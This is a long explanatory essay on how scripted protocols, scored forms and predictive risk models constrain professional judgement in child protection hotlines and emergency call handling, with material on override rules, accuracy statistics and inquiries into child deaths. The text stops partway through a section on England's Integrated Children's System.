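# Decision tools and professional judgement in child protection and emergency call handling

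## What does it mean for a tool to guide or to constrain a professional?

A decision tool is any script, form, score or alert that indicates what a practitioner should ask, how serious a case is or what to do. Child protection agencies and emergency call centres rely on such tools for much the same reason. The people who answer their phones make quick decisions about strangers, based on whatever the caller mentions.

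A child protection hotline worker who takes a report from a teacher, a police officer or a neighbour decides whether to screen it in (accept it for investigation) or screen it out (close it). In 2025 the Los Angeles County hotline screened about 50,000 calls alleging abuse or neglect of 93,000 children, and passed on about 30,000 for investigation (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). The intake office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, makes more than 80 such decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

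When someone rings about a feverish toddler, the call taker must decide whether to send an ambulance, arrange for a doctor within a few hours, or advise the caller to stay at home. In England, call takers often have no clinical background. The whole 111 urgent-care line and half the ambulance services there use one set of scripted questions, NHS Pathways. NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* describes its users as specially trained non-clinical staff, with clinicians available to advise them or take over the call. Training is short. Practice Plus Group (2025), which recruits call takers for 111, offers a six-week course with three assessments and one chance to resit. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* gives the licence requirement as ten weeks, including supervised practice.

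### Four kinds of tool, six degrees of constraint

NHS Pathways is a triage protocol, a fixed set of questions whose answers lead to a priority level or a type of response, called the disposition. The call taker first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, then picks the part of the body that troubles the patient most. The questions that follow cover dangerous possibilities before milder ones, so a long call usually means a less serious problem.

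On a scored form, the worker ticks defined items about a family, and the answers add up to a level such as "low" or "very high". The form is an actuarial tool if its items and weights come from statistics on past cases rather than expert agreement. A predictive risk score is calculated by a computer from stored records, without the worker ticking anything. Allegheny County's score runs from 1 to 20, and its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 old referrals. The last kind of tool is the live alert, a warning that software shows unprompted while the practitioner is working on a case, for instance that the patient on the line may be in cardiac arrest.

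The source of a tool's information matters. A protocol or form depends on what the practitioner asks and how they record the answer. A score computed from records can reflect a history the caller never mentioned, but it can also leave out everything the caller has just described.

The agency decides how tightly each of these tools constrains professionals when it writes the rules for using it. The possible rules range roughly from loose to tight.

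1. Information only. The practitioner sees the output and may do anything with it. Jørgensen and Nissen (2022), in *Making sense of decision support systems*, followed the development of a tool of this kind in Copenhagen. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 past referrals, together with social workers' own verdicts on them, so that it could label a new referral as acute or not. The social worker still decides.
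2. Default. One decision stands unless somebody changes it. In Allegheny County, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household sets the decision to "screen in". A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or older, sets it to "screen out". Intake supervisors can change either, and regularly do.
3. Override with a written reason. An override is a human decision that departs from what the tool recommends. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's child welfare record system, a worker who overrides the calculated risk level in a case review must describe the reasons in detail, or nobody can approve the review.
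4. Override with a second person's consent. The hotline policy of Los Angeles County DCFS, the county's child protection agency, tells workers to document any override of the hotline form and to get a supervisor's approval where the rules call for it.
5. No override. NHS Pathways comes close to this for the non-clinical call taker. As NHS England's *How it works* explains, only trained clinicians can open the module for re-assessing a call. The call taker can hand the call over, but that moves the decision to someone else.
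6. Automatic action. If the answers to the opening NHS Pathways questions are serious enough, they trigger an ambulance, and the call taker need ask nothing further.

The same rule can constrain some people more than others. Allegheny's default constrains the screener much more than the supervisor, because the screener has to persuade the supervisor to override it. A rule's wording also doesn't determine how staff use it in practice. Allegheny staff once worked with a flag called "auto screen-in", which sounds like automatic action. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that it was only a default, and that staff followed it in 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Conversely, some Allegheny screeners told researchers that they felt pushed to follow the score, or were reluctant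 to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, though in principle they were free to disagree.

### Up or down

A professional can override a tool upward, by choosing a stronger response than it recommends, or downward, by choosing a weaker one. Treating these overrides as a single category is a mistake because they fail in different ways.

Suppose a call taker sends an ambulance that the protocol did not call for. If the call taker is wrong, a crew loses an hour, and another patient may wait longer. If the call taker instead cancels an ambulance and is wrong, the patient may die. Wrongly closing a report about a child can likewise do more harm than wrongly investigating one, although an unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family that did nothing wrong. An unnecessary ambulance or investigation tends to come to light, because somebody goes and looks. When a worker wrongly closes a report,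 nobody visits, and the agency may learn of the error only when the child is hurt and comes to its attention again.

Los Angeles County sets stricter conditions for closing a report with a low risk score than for closely supervising an investigation with a high one. Since July 2025, three of its offices have used a predictive risk score to identify reports that the hotline screened in but that staff might safely close. Besides a low score, the report must have a five-day response time, contain no current allegation of physical abuse, sexual abuse or severe neglect, and involve no adult with an earlier substantiated allegation, among other conditions. Of 2,005 investigations in five months, 1,167 scored in the bottom half for risk, but only 378 met all the criteria. Staff then read the hotline worker's narrative, discuss the cases that remain, and need a senior manager's approval to close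 one. An investigation qualifies for closer supervision if the score is in the highest tenth and the child is aged ten or under.

### Why bind people, and why not

The usual first argument for constraint is consistency. Before Allegheny County had its score, different screeners made different decisions on similar reports. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners sent nearly half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here means what the later score would have measured, and some screeners were presumably acting on something the caller said, so these decisions were not necessarily mistakes. But a family's chance of an investigation shouldn't depend on who answers the phone, as it partly did before the tool.

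A second argument comes from the staff. Someone six weeks into the job has no store of past cases to draw on, so "use your judgement" is poor advice. A fixed order of questions at least ensures that they ask about breathing before they ask about a rash.

Experienced people also make mistakes. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a UK government blog, follows a fictional London social worker called Molly. One morning she hears of a child who died after an agency dismissed reports of shouting parents. Later a neighbour rings about shouting and slammed doors. The tool rates the child low risk, but Molly sends the case for a face-to-face assessment anyway, mainly because of the morning's news and not the facts of the call.

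Constraint also makes it easier to hold people to account, because an auditor can compare a recorded call with the questions the call taker should have asked. NHS England's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* says that every NHS Pathways user has some live calls audited, and that staff who are inexperienced or rarely work are audited more often. Recorded overrides also help managers check the tool. In a guide for American courts deciding on release before trial, the Bureau of Justice Assistance expects some overrides wherever a tool leaves out relevant circumstances, and treats the override rate as a sign of how far practitioners agree with the tool.

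The classic account of why discretion survives all this comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. His subject was teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide latitude over what people get from the state. Their individual decisions, he argued, add up to the policy that citizens actually experience, whatever the legislature had in mind. Lipsky offered several reasons why managers cannot simply abolish this latitude. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. Others demand a response to the particular human being, and the public wants that response: it asks for impartiality and also for compassion in special circumstances. Discretion also props up workers' self-regard and clients' belief that the worker can help them. (That last reason explains why discretion persists.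 It is no evidence that the decisions are any good.)

Lipsky thought that workers with too many cases and too little time fall back on shortcuts and stereotypes, so he was not defending free judgement. He described reformers as alternating between limiting discretion and widening it. In one of his examples, some health planners were writing a set format for untrained ambulance dispatchers while others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals, who would be more alert to what was wrong with people.

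He also showed how professionals can exercise discretion covertly. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors apparently put patients on the pre-admission list with no real expectation of admitting them. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. Similarly, a call taker or social worker who cannot change an outcome may still choose how to record the answer that leads to it. If an agency bans overrides, its staff could make the same departures from the tool's recommendations without leaving a record of them.

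In both child protection and emergency call handling, the strongest reason to leave room for professional judgement is that tools lack information. All three Los Angeles offices found that neglect reports were sometimes flagged as low risk even though their narrative plainly called for an investigation. These families typically scored low because they had little history in the county's records. Scores of this kind can be similar for a safe family and for one that nobody has reported before.

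Rare cases raise a similar difficulty. In another of the blog's examples, the tool rates a child who has missed a week of school as low risk. Molly rings the mother, finds her wildly erratic, suspects acute psychosis and escalates the case. A statistical tool would be very unlikely to catch something so uncommon.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a tool that gets a case wrong will get it wrong again when given the same answers. Community Pharmacy Devon's *Pharmacy First Referrals Requiring Escalation* warns pharmacists not to tell a patient who needs more urgent care to ring 111 again, because the patient will probably go through the same triage and may end up back where they started. It advises the pharmacist to ring the line for healthcare professionals instead.

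Filling in a tool also takes skill. In Los Angeles, the most common error with the risk form is completing it for the wrong household, such as the home of a parent whom nobody has accused. The result is often "low" or "moderate", which favours closing the report. A rule about overrides would not catch this error, because nobody has formally overridden the tool.

### How often is the tool right?

How tightly a tool should bind professionals depends partly on how often it errs and in which direction. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool or person detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the tool or person correctly leaves unflagged. A call taker looking at an alert most wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true ones, and neither sensitivity nor specificity gives that figure.

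A hypothetical alert system with 85 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity screens 10,000 calls, of which 1 percent are true emergencies.

| | True emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 85 | 297 | 382 |
| No alert | 15 | 9,603 | 9,618 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system catches 85 of the 100 emergencies. It also raises a false alert on 3 percent of the other 9,900 calls, or 297 calls. So 85 of 382 alerts are right, or about 22 percent. Most alerts are false even though the system is right about 97 percent of non-emergencies, because non-emergencies are so much more common. If one call in ten were an emergency, about 76 percent of the same system's alerts would be right. A positive predictive value measured in one call centre therefore may not hold in another.

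The developers' test of the Los Angeles score shows the same trade-off with real figures. Of the children in the highest-scoring tenth, 56.9 percent entered foster care within 24 months (the positive predictive value). That tenth contained 40.8 percent of all the children who entered care (the sensitivity), so most of the children the score was meant to find ranked lower. A "true case" here is a placement in foster care, which is not the same as harm. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.83, which they wrongly describe as correct classification in 83 percent of test cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered care scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not.

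Error rates like these affect how people treat a tool. A call taker who dismissed every alert in the invented example would be right 78 percent of the time, but would also dismiss 85 correct warnings. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after many false ones, and even careful, hardworking people can develop it.

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Molly's case is also an example. A caller reports three weeks of bruises on a girl's arms and legs, the tool rates the risk as low, and Molly closes the case despite her misgivings. The absence of an alert may be harder to resist than an explicit output. In the example, the system gives no alert on 9,618 calls and is wrong about only 15 of them, so a call taker who learns to relax when no alert appears will rarely find that it was a mistake.

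Neither tendency is inevitable. During the first year that Allegheny used its score, a fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), as summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. This suggests that the screeners did not defer blindly to the tool. But they had the family's records and the caller's account, whereas a call taker half a minute into an emergency call has far less information for checking a tool's output.

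## How do child protection tools turn a report into a recommendation?

Agencies rarely use a single tool to get from a report about a child to a decision. Suppose a preschool teacher calls a hotline about a four-year-old boy who has arrived hungry and unwashed three times in two weeks. Yesterday his mother smelled of alcohol when she collected him. The agency may have a separate form for each decision it has to make: whether to investigate, how soon to visit, whether the boy can stay at home tonight, and whether to keep working with the family after the investigation.

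In much of the United States, the forms come from Structured Decision Making (SDM), a system published by the nonprofit Evident Change. About two thirds of states use some version of its risk form, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services. At the Los Angeles hotline, the screener uses SDM forms to decide whether the teacher's account meets the legal threshold for a visit and, if so, whether someone should go immediately or within five days. Most of this work is comparing an account with written definitions. Los Angeles County DCFS tells staff to read each definition to the end, check whether it uses "and" or "or", and not enter "unknown" for a question that nobody asked.

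Kentucky also uses SDM at intake. Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, describes a pre-screening stage and an automatic screen-out before the screener gets to the allegations. The software then recommends a decision, which staff can reconsider in consultation before they make it final. The memorandum also lists common critiques: the criteria for accepting a report are narrower than the statute, staff do not link repeated reports, and neglect screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty. The last two could matter for the boy, because two neighbours may already have rung about him and he may be hungry because his mother has run out of money.

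### From a safety check to a risk level

If the hotline screens the report in, an investigator visits and fills in a safety assessment. Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessments Procedure Manual* (2026), written for Arkansas, lists 14 possible threats for the investigator to mark yes or no. They include a caregiver who does not meet the child's immediate need for food, clothing or supervision, and a caregiver whose substance abuse seriously impairs their ability to look after the child.

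The tool assigns no points to the answers. If every answer is "no", the decision is "safe". If any answer is "yes", the worker has to consider whether a written plan could protect the boy at home. The plan needs a caregiver who is able and willing to take part, and at least one supporting adult who had nothing to do with the allegation. If no plan would work, the decision is "unsafe" and the agency looks for a placement elsewhere.

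This is a guided-judgement form. Such forms generally rest on expert agreement about what matters, and they set which factors the worker considers and how the terms are defined. The worker still has to judge whether this mother's drinking "seriously impairs" her, or whether an aunt who promises to help will turn up.

The worker completes the risk assessment, an actuarial form, before the agency decides whether to open a case. The form assigns points for characteristics that, in past investigations, were more common among families who later came back to the agency's attention. The Arkansas items include the age of the youngest child, the number of earlier reports, violence in the household over the past year, housing, and the caregivers' mental health and use of alcohol and drugs. The answers produce one total for neglect and another for abuse, and the higher total sets the family's risk level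 (low, moderate, high or very high). If the level is high or very high, the recommendation is to refer the family to services. If it is low or moderate, the recommendation is against opening a case, unless the safety assessment found threats.

The level indicates how likely the family is to come back into the child protection system within the period given in the manual, 12 to 18 months. It is not the probability that someone will hurt the boy.

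Workers may add points only for what they can support. If the mother denies drinking and nobody confirms the teacher's impression, the worker must answer "no", and the item adds no points.

### Two kinds of override, both upward

SDM distinguishes policy overrides from discretionary ones. A policy override automatically rates the family "very high", whatever the score, in any of four situations: abuse or neglect has injured a child under three; a child has been sexually abused and the perpetrator probably still has access; a child has a serious non-accidental injury that requires medical treatment; or a caregiver's abuse or neglect has ever caused a child's death.

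Evident Change's reasoning is that even a low likelihood of a very serious event justifies intensive work with the family. So a policy override doesn't imply that the score was a bad forecast. It replaces a question about likelihood with one about severity. ("Override" is a slightly odd name for it, since the worker who ticks the box is following a rule that the agency wrote in advance.)

The discretionary override lets workers use their own judgement. A worker who thinks the level is too low may raise it by one step, with a supervisor's approval. The reason must be specific and factual, and must not repeat anything the form has already counted. Suppose the boy's family is rated "moderate", and the score already includes the mother's drinking. Raising the level because the worker thinks drinking deserves more points would be a mistake that Evident Change calls "doubling down". But she may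 raise it if she learns that the grandmother who did most of the cooking has just moved away, provided the form has no item for that.

Raising this family's risk level by one step, from moderate to high, changes the recommendation from leaving the case unopened to referring the family to services. The other two possible steps, from low to moderate and from high to very high, don't change the recommendation about services.

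Nobody may use a discretionary override to lower the level. Evident Change gives two reasons. First, workers complete the form soon after meeting a family and add points only where they have enough information, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high. Second, an agency that wrongly leaves a family alone often has no chance to correct the mistake.

The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker than it looks. If workers left similar gaps in the old cases from which researchers derived the points, the cut-offs between levels already allow for missing information. The ban on lowering the risk level also affects what is recorded more than what happens to the family, because a worker can still take a different action from the recommended one if she explains why at the end of the form.

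### Is a formula more accurate than a worker?

The argument for adding up points comes largely from outside child protection. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the American psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage also held against more experienced professionals.

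*Predicting Child Maltreatment*, a 2017 meta-analysis by the Dutch researcher Claudia van der Put and colleagues, covered 30 studies of 27 risk assessment instruments. The average area under the curve was 0.68, where random guessing would score 0.5. Actuarial instruments outperformed those that relied on clinical judgement, but both kinds use a form, so the comparison doesn't show how well workers would do without one. The instruments were worse at predicting repeated maltreatment than a first occurrence, and many families who reach a risk assessment have been reported before.

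An average across instruments also doesn't show how well the particular tool a worker uses performs. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a 2022 scoping review by McNellan and colleagues found very little evidence supporting most risk assessment tools.

The county also cites a test of an SDM form against a predictive risk score. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built a trial model for California in 2018 using child protection records alone. They compared the 7 percent of children the model rated most at risk with a group of the same size that the SDM risk form had rated "very high".

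| Later outcome | Highest-risk group by predictive model | Highest-risk group by SDM form |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three further referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Substantiated allegation | 33.0% | 12.8% |

These are large differences. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Putnam-Hornstein helped to develop the Allegheny model, on which the Californian one was closely based. The model may have done better partly because foster care was the kind of outcome it was designed for, but it also did better on further referrals and substantiated allegations, which are much closer to what the SDM form is meant to predict.

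The county suggests that a form might do worse because it has to be short enough for a busy worker to finish, some of its items are subjective, workers make mistakes filling it in, and few agencies check it against local cases. But a worker with a form has met the family, while a model that uses only records has no information about the grandmother.

### Allegheny County: from records to a default

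If the teacher had rung in Pittsburgh, her call would have gone to Allegheny County, which had no assessment tool until it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. In Pennsylvania, reports alleging abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, must lead to an investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county can choose whether to investigate reports of a risk of harm, known as general protective services referrals, and the tool is designed for these. The boy's report would probably be one of them.

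The screener checks the details with the teacher and against official sources, and adds any other relevant household members. The software then looks up the names in the county's data warehouse. Even before the tool, screeners had to review relevant records about the people in a report, but they could not efficiently find and make sense of everything the county held.

Next comes the model. For the first version, its developers examined 800 features of the records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, looking for those that best predicted what happened to the children later. For the second version, which went live in December 2018, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explored several statistical methods, among them logistic regression and a variant called LASSO. Logistic regression estimates a probability p like this:

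p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact from the records, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b is that fact's weight. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the outcomes of the old cases as probable as possible. With hundreds of facts to choose from, it will also give weight to some that match those outcomes only by coincidence. LASSO discourages this by adding a penalty proportional to |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|, so a fact gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions appreciably, and many weights end up at exactly zero.

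The model is similar to the SDM risk form. Both add up weighted characteristics that were more common in past families with a certain outcome. The model can use far more characteristics, and nobody has to fill anything in.

The software converts the result into a score from 1 to 20 that ranks referrals by estimated risk. Each score covers about a twentieth of referrals, so a referral that scores 20 is among the riskiest 5 percent by the model's estimate. The scores don't correspond to round-numbered probabilities. The county's rules then combine the score with the children's ages. As of April 2024, they worked as follows.

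| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
| 18 to 20 | All 16 or over | The score | None |
| 13 to 17 | Any age | The score | None |
| 1 to 12 | At least one under 7 | The score | None |
| 1 to 12 | All 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |

Because the boy is four, even the lowest score would not make closing his case the default. The age condition matters because 12 is above the middle of the scale, and closing every report that scores 12 or lower would be reckless if the rule covered babies.

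When a protocol applies, the screener sees its name instead of the score, and so cannot tell an 18 from a 20. An intake supervisor may override either default. Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so that it cannot influence their judgement of the family.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An earlier version of the page called it the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. Unless the county has changed the model's target since 2024, the current wording overstates what the tool predicts.

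Removal is an unreliable measure of harm. If a parent beats a child and nobody finds out, the records show no removal, and the child counts as safe in the model's training data. If an agency mistakes poverty for neglect and takes a child away, the model learns to predict removal for similar families. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, has called such models self-fulfilling prophecies. In remarks quoted in Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, he argues that a family whose poverty was mistaken for neglect will probably still be poor a year later, and the agency will probably make the same mistake again. The model's prediction then comes true even though nobody has harmed a child.

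Measuring how accurately a model predicts removals can't settle this, because a model that predicted every removal would also reproduce every mistake and prejudice in those decisions. Old screening decisions add to the problem, because if a screener closed a report in 2012 and no removal followed, the child may have been safe or nobody may have investigated.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes this objection: "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" There are several replies to it.

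One is that no database records harm as such, so any model has to predict something else in its place, and removal is a more demanding choice than most. It takes a judge. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. (The SDM risk form, with its "future system involvement", is open to Wexler's objection too, and has attracted much less of this criticism.)

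Another reply is that the rules prevent investigators from seeing the score, so a high score cannot directly affect the decision to remove a child. It can still affect that decision indirectly, because it makes an investigation more likely, and an agency is very unlikely to remove a child from a family it never visits.

The best evidence for the defence comes from hospitals. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan and others on the development team matched the scores of Allegheny children with hospital records. High-scoring children had gone to hospital with injuries more often than low-scoring ones. Child protection workers do not decide which children go to hospital with injuries, so the score must reflect something besides the agency's own habits. The hospital evidence is less helpful for neglect, because a child who is often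 hungry or left alone may never see a doctor about it. Neglect is also where poverty and maltreatment are easiest to confuse.

The remaining defence is that the tool is better than what it replaced. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, told the Associated Press in 2022 that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". In an ethical review that the county lists among its evaluations, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than what came before. An unaided screener can also mistake poverty for neglect. But accuracy has to be measured against some recorded outcome, and if that outcome is removal, the argument is circular. Whether someone finds the score useful will then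 depend on whether they trust the courts to remove roughly the right children.

The tool is still in use in 2026. The US Justice Department has been examining it for possible civil rights violations. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter's account, reported in July that the inquiry had not yet produced any public findings.

### New York: a score that selects cases for review

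In 2018, an internal team at New York City's Administration for Children's Services launched a model that estimates a different target, the chance that a child will suffer severe harm. The team trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that had ended in such harm, according to internal documents obtained for The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

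Severe harm is much closer than removal to what the public wants an agency to prevent. It is also very rare, so even a good model raises many false alerts. The agency acknowledged in its audit that the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it flags "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol.

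A tool that is usually wrong may still be acceptable, depending on what happens to the families it flags. In New York, these families are already under investigation. The agency opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give only 200 or 300 a month an additional review, so it uses the tool's score to choose which ones. A senior specialist reviews each chosen case, may call a meeting with the investigators, and can direct them to take steps they might have skipped, such as interviewing more relatives or consulting a clinician. A false flag takes up staff time and burdens the family, since investigators may ring the child's teacher or return to the flat, but it does not by itself open an investigation into a family the agency would have left alone.

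The model uses 279 variables, including earlier injuries to a child, past dealings with the agency, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the neighbourhood, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. A mother in Brownsville, one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods, can do very little about most of these. Race is not one of the variables, though the audit acknowledged that geography may be a partial proxy for it.

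New York's child protection agency does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the algorithm flags a case. One advantage is that caseworkers cannot defer to a score they don't know, but nobody close to the family can point out that the records behind the score are wrong. Caseworkers also see no output that they could override, unlike supervisors in Allegheny, who can override a default.

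The agency has not studied whether the extra reviews change what happens to children. Its spokesperson told The Markup that designing an experiment to test this was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because an agency that reviews every case above a cut-off can compare the families just above it with those just below. The two groups have nearly identical measured risk, and comparing them would not deny any family a review it would otherwise have had.

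By the summer of 2026, the original model was one of six, Defector reported. The agency maintains that the models need no public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review. City law does require a yearly disclosure, and NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers a record number of tools and agencies. Defector objects that the disclosures leave out the details that would matter to a family, including what data the models were trained on and how caseworkers use the models.

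### Los Angeles: a score for supervisors

Los Angeles County's risk stratification model predicts placement in foster care, as Allegheny's does. Like New York's, it is used after the hotline has screened a report in, so the teacher's call would already have been through the SDM hotline forms. Managers use high scores to pick investigations for closer supervision. In three offices, they also use low scores to find investigations that they might safely close early.

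The county began the pilot in 2021. In 2024 it announced that it had found no increase in racial bias and would adopt the model permanently.

Los Angeles County also kept the SDM forms. At the end of an investigation, its software combines the risk level with the safety decision and displays a recommendation to close the referral, refer the family to services or open a case. A family can have two risk estimates, one calculated from records before anyone visits and one from a form that a worker fills in after meeting them. If the boy's mother had no history with the county, her first score might well be low, but an investigator who then found empty cupboards and bottles under the sink could still get a "high" risk level from the form. The investigator would not have to follow the earlier score, although it might have affected how much attention her supervisor had given the case by then.

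Other agencies may soon face the same choice about where to use a score. PMC Intelligence Desk reported that applications closed in July 2026 for a federal programme offering up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare. The funding notice covers tools for hotline intake and tools that flag high-risk cases during investigations.

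## What did inquiries into deaths from abuse say about procedures, forms and scores?

Governments tend to rewrite child protection rules after a child dies and newspapers ask why. This happened repeatedly in England between 2000 and 2011. An inquiry into one death criticised professionals for ignoring simple procedures, and the government then built procedures and deadlines into social workers' software. Another child died in one of the same London boroughs, and a review for a new government concluded that social workers were putting too much effort into compliance.

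### Victoria Climbié and the procedures nobody followed

Victoria Climbié was eight years old when she died in London in February 2000. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, had brought her to England with the promise of a better life. Kouao and Carl Manning, who lived with them, beat her and kept her tied up in a bath in an unheated room. The pathologist counted 128 injuries. A court convicted both adults of murder. Ministers asked Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, to find out how her death had happened.

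*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that four social services departments, two police child protection teams and a specialist centre run by the NSPCC, a children's charity, had some contact with Victoria's case. Two hospitals had admitted her because staff suspected deliberate harm. Ten months after the first referral, these services knew little more about her than they had at the start. Haringey, one of the boroughs involved, closed her case on the day she died.

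The inquiry's barrister listed 12 occasions when somebody could have stepped in, and others emerged later. Laming wrote that none of them called for great skill, and that some required only that a manager look in a case file. He was amazed that nobody had followed procedures he considered fairly straightforward. A senior Metropolitan Police officer told him that Haringey's investigation, in the A to Z of investigations, "did not get to B". In the last weeks of Victoria's life, a social worker called at her home several times, got no answer and assumed that the family had moved away. Victoria may have been lying in the bath a few yards from the door. This is a strong argument for a rule that a worker must see the child, or find out where she has gone, before assuming that the family has moved.

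But the boroughs had plenty of written procedures. Haringey had 13 documents of policies, procedures and guidance on children's services. Ealing's field work manual was so old that it did not mention the Children Act 1989, the main law on the subject. Two senior managers in Haringey thought that some of their staff had trouble reading the guidance. Laming thought the bigger problem was that there was so much guidance and it was so dense. He proposed judging such material by whether it helped staff do their job.

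He also aimed most of his criticism at managers rather than the frontline workers who had met Victoria. He wrote that good administrative procedures were essential but could not replace effective management, and that he had heard too many senior people defend their work by describing bureaucratic activity. His 108 recommendations included a feasibility study for a national database of children, in which each new contact with a key service would add an entry. The database was meant to let a doctor, a police officer and a social worker who each knew one part of a child's story see the other parts.

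The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A management solution to keeping children safe* argued that the evidence did not justify placing so much blame on the organisation of social services and the mistakes of individuals, and that Laming's remedies were likely to be ineffective or harmful. Reder and Duncan (2004), in *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report*, pointed out that earlier inquiries had already called for better training, practice and resources, but nobody had adequately carried out those recommendations.

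### What can an inquiry into a death show?

Laming acknowledged that people often judge these cases with the benefit of hindsight. He thought Victoria's case was different because nobody had hidden her away. He was largely right, since failing to open a file is a fault whatever happens afterwards.

Hindsight is more misleading when the signs are ambiguous. In 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection. Part one of *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2010) says that a minor injury can turn out, once everyone knows the full story, to have been visible evidence of serious abuse, though at the time it was one minor injury among very many. A worker may also be right that the danger to a child is low and still see that child killed, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so the death alone doesn't show that the judgement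 was bad.

An inquiry that starts from a death is also limited in what it can conclude about a rule, because the investigators never examine the cases in which the same rule kept a child safe.

| | Workers followed the rule | Workers departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 18 | 6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 cases | 2 | 6 |

Someone who studied only the 24 deaths would find that workers had followed the rule in 18 of them, and might conclude that it gives children little protection. Yet children were three times as likely to die when workers departed from it. (Even the full table would not prove that the rule saved anybody, since workers may depart from it mainly in cases that already look desperate.)

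The same gap makes it hard to learn from a death in which somebody broke a rule. Investigators can show that a social worker skipped a step that would probably have revealed the abuse, but not how often her colleagues skip it without harm, or what else they would have to neglect to do it every time.

An inquiry is good at reconstructing what happened. Laming could establish who knew what, which letters people had misunderstood, and whether a busy worker could realistically have used the available guidance. Such findings can show that a rule is unworkable, or that a system can fail in a way nobody had expected. But they don't measure how a rule performs across thousands of ordinary cases, so they are weak support for imposing a new one everywhere.

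### Procedures move into the computer

Some of the new procedures predated Laming's report. In 2000 the government had issued a national framework for assessing children in need, which made the "initial assessment" a distinct stage. The inquiry's criticism of how boroughs handled referrals made that stage seem even more important. The Integrated Children's System (ICS) then built the process into social workers' record-keeping software. Local authorities bought their own versions from various suppliers, but every version had to meet national requirements.

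The ICS took workers through set steps and standard forms, and kept a record that managers could audit. A department had one day after receiving a referral to decide how to respond and log the decision. If it decided on an initial assessment, staff had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment. Unlike a risk score, the system left the conclusion to the social worker but set the steps and deadlines for reaching it.

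In *The Chiasmus of Design*, Wastell, White and Broadhurst describe what happened when busy teams had to work this way. From 2007, their research group observed initial assessment teams in five authorities in England and Wales for around 240 days, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups. A typical English department received about 300 referrals a month. In four of the five areas, staff received more reports than they could manage.

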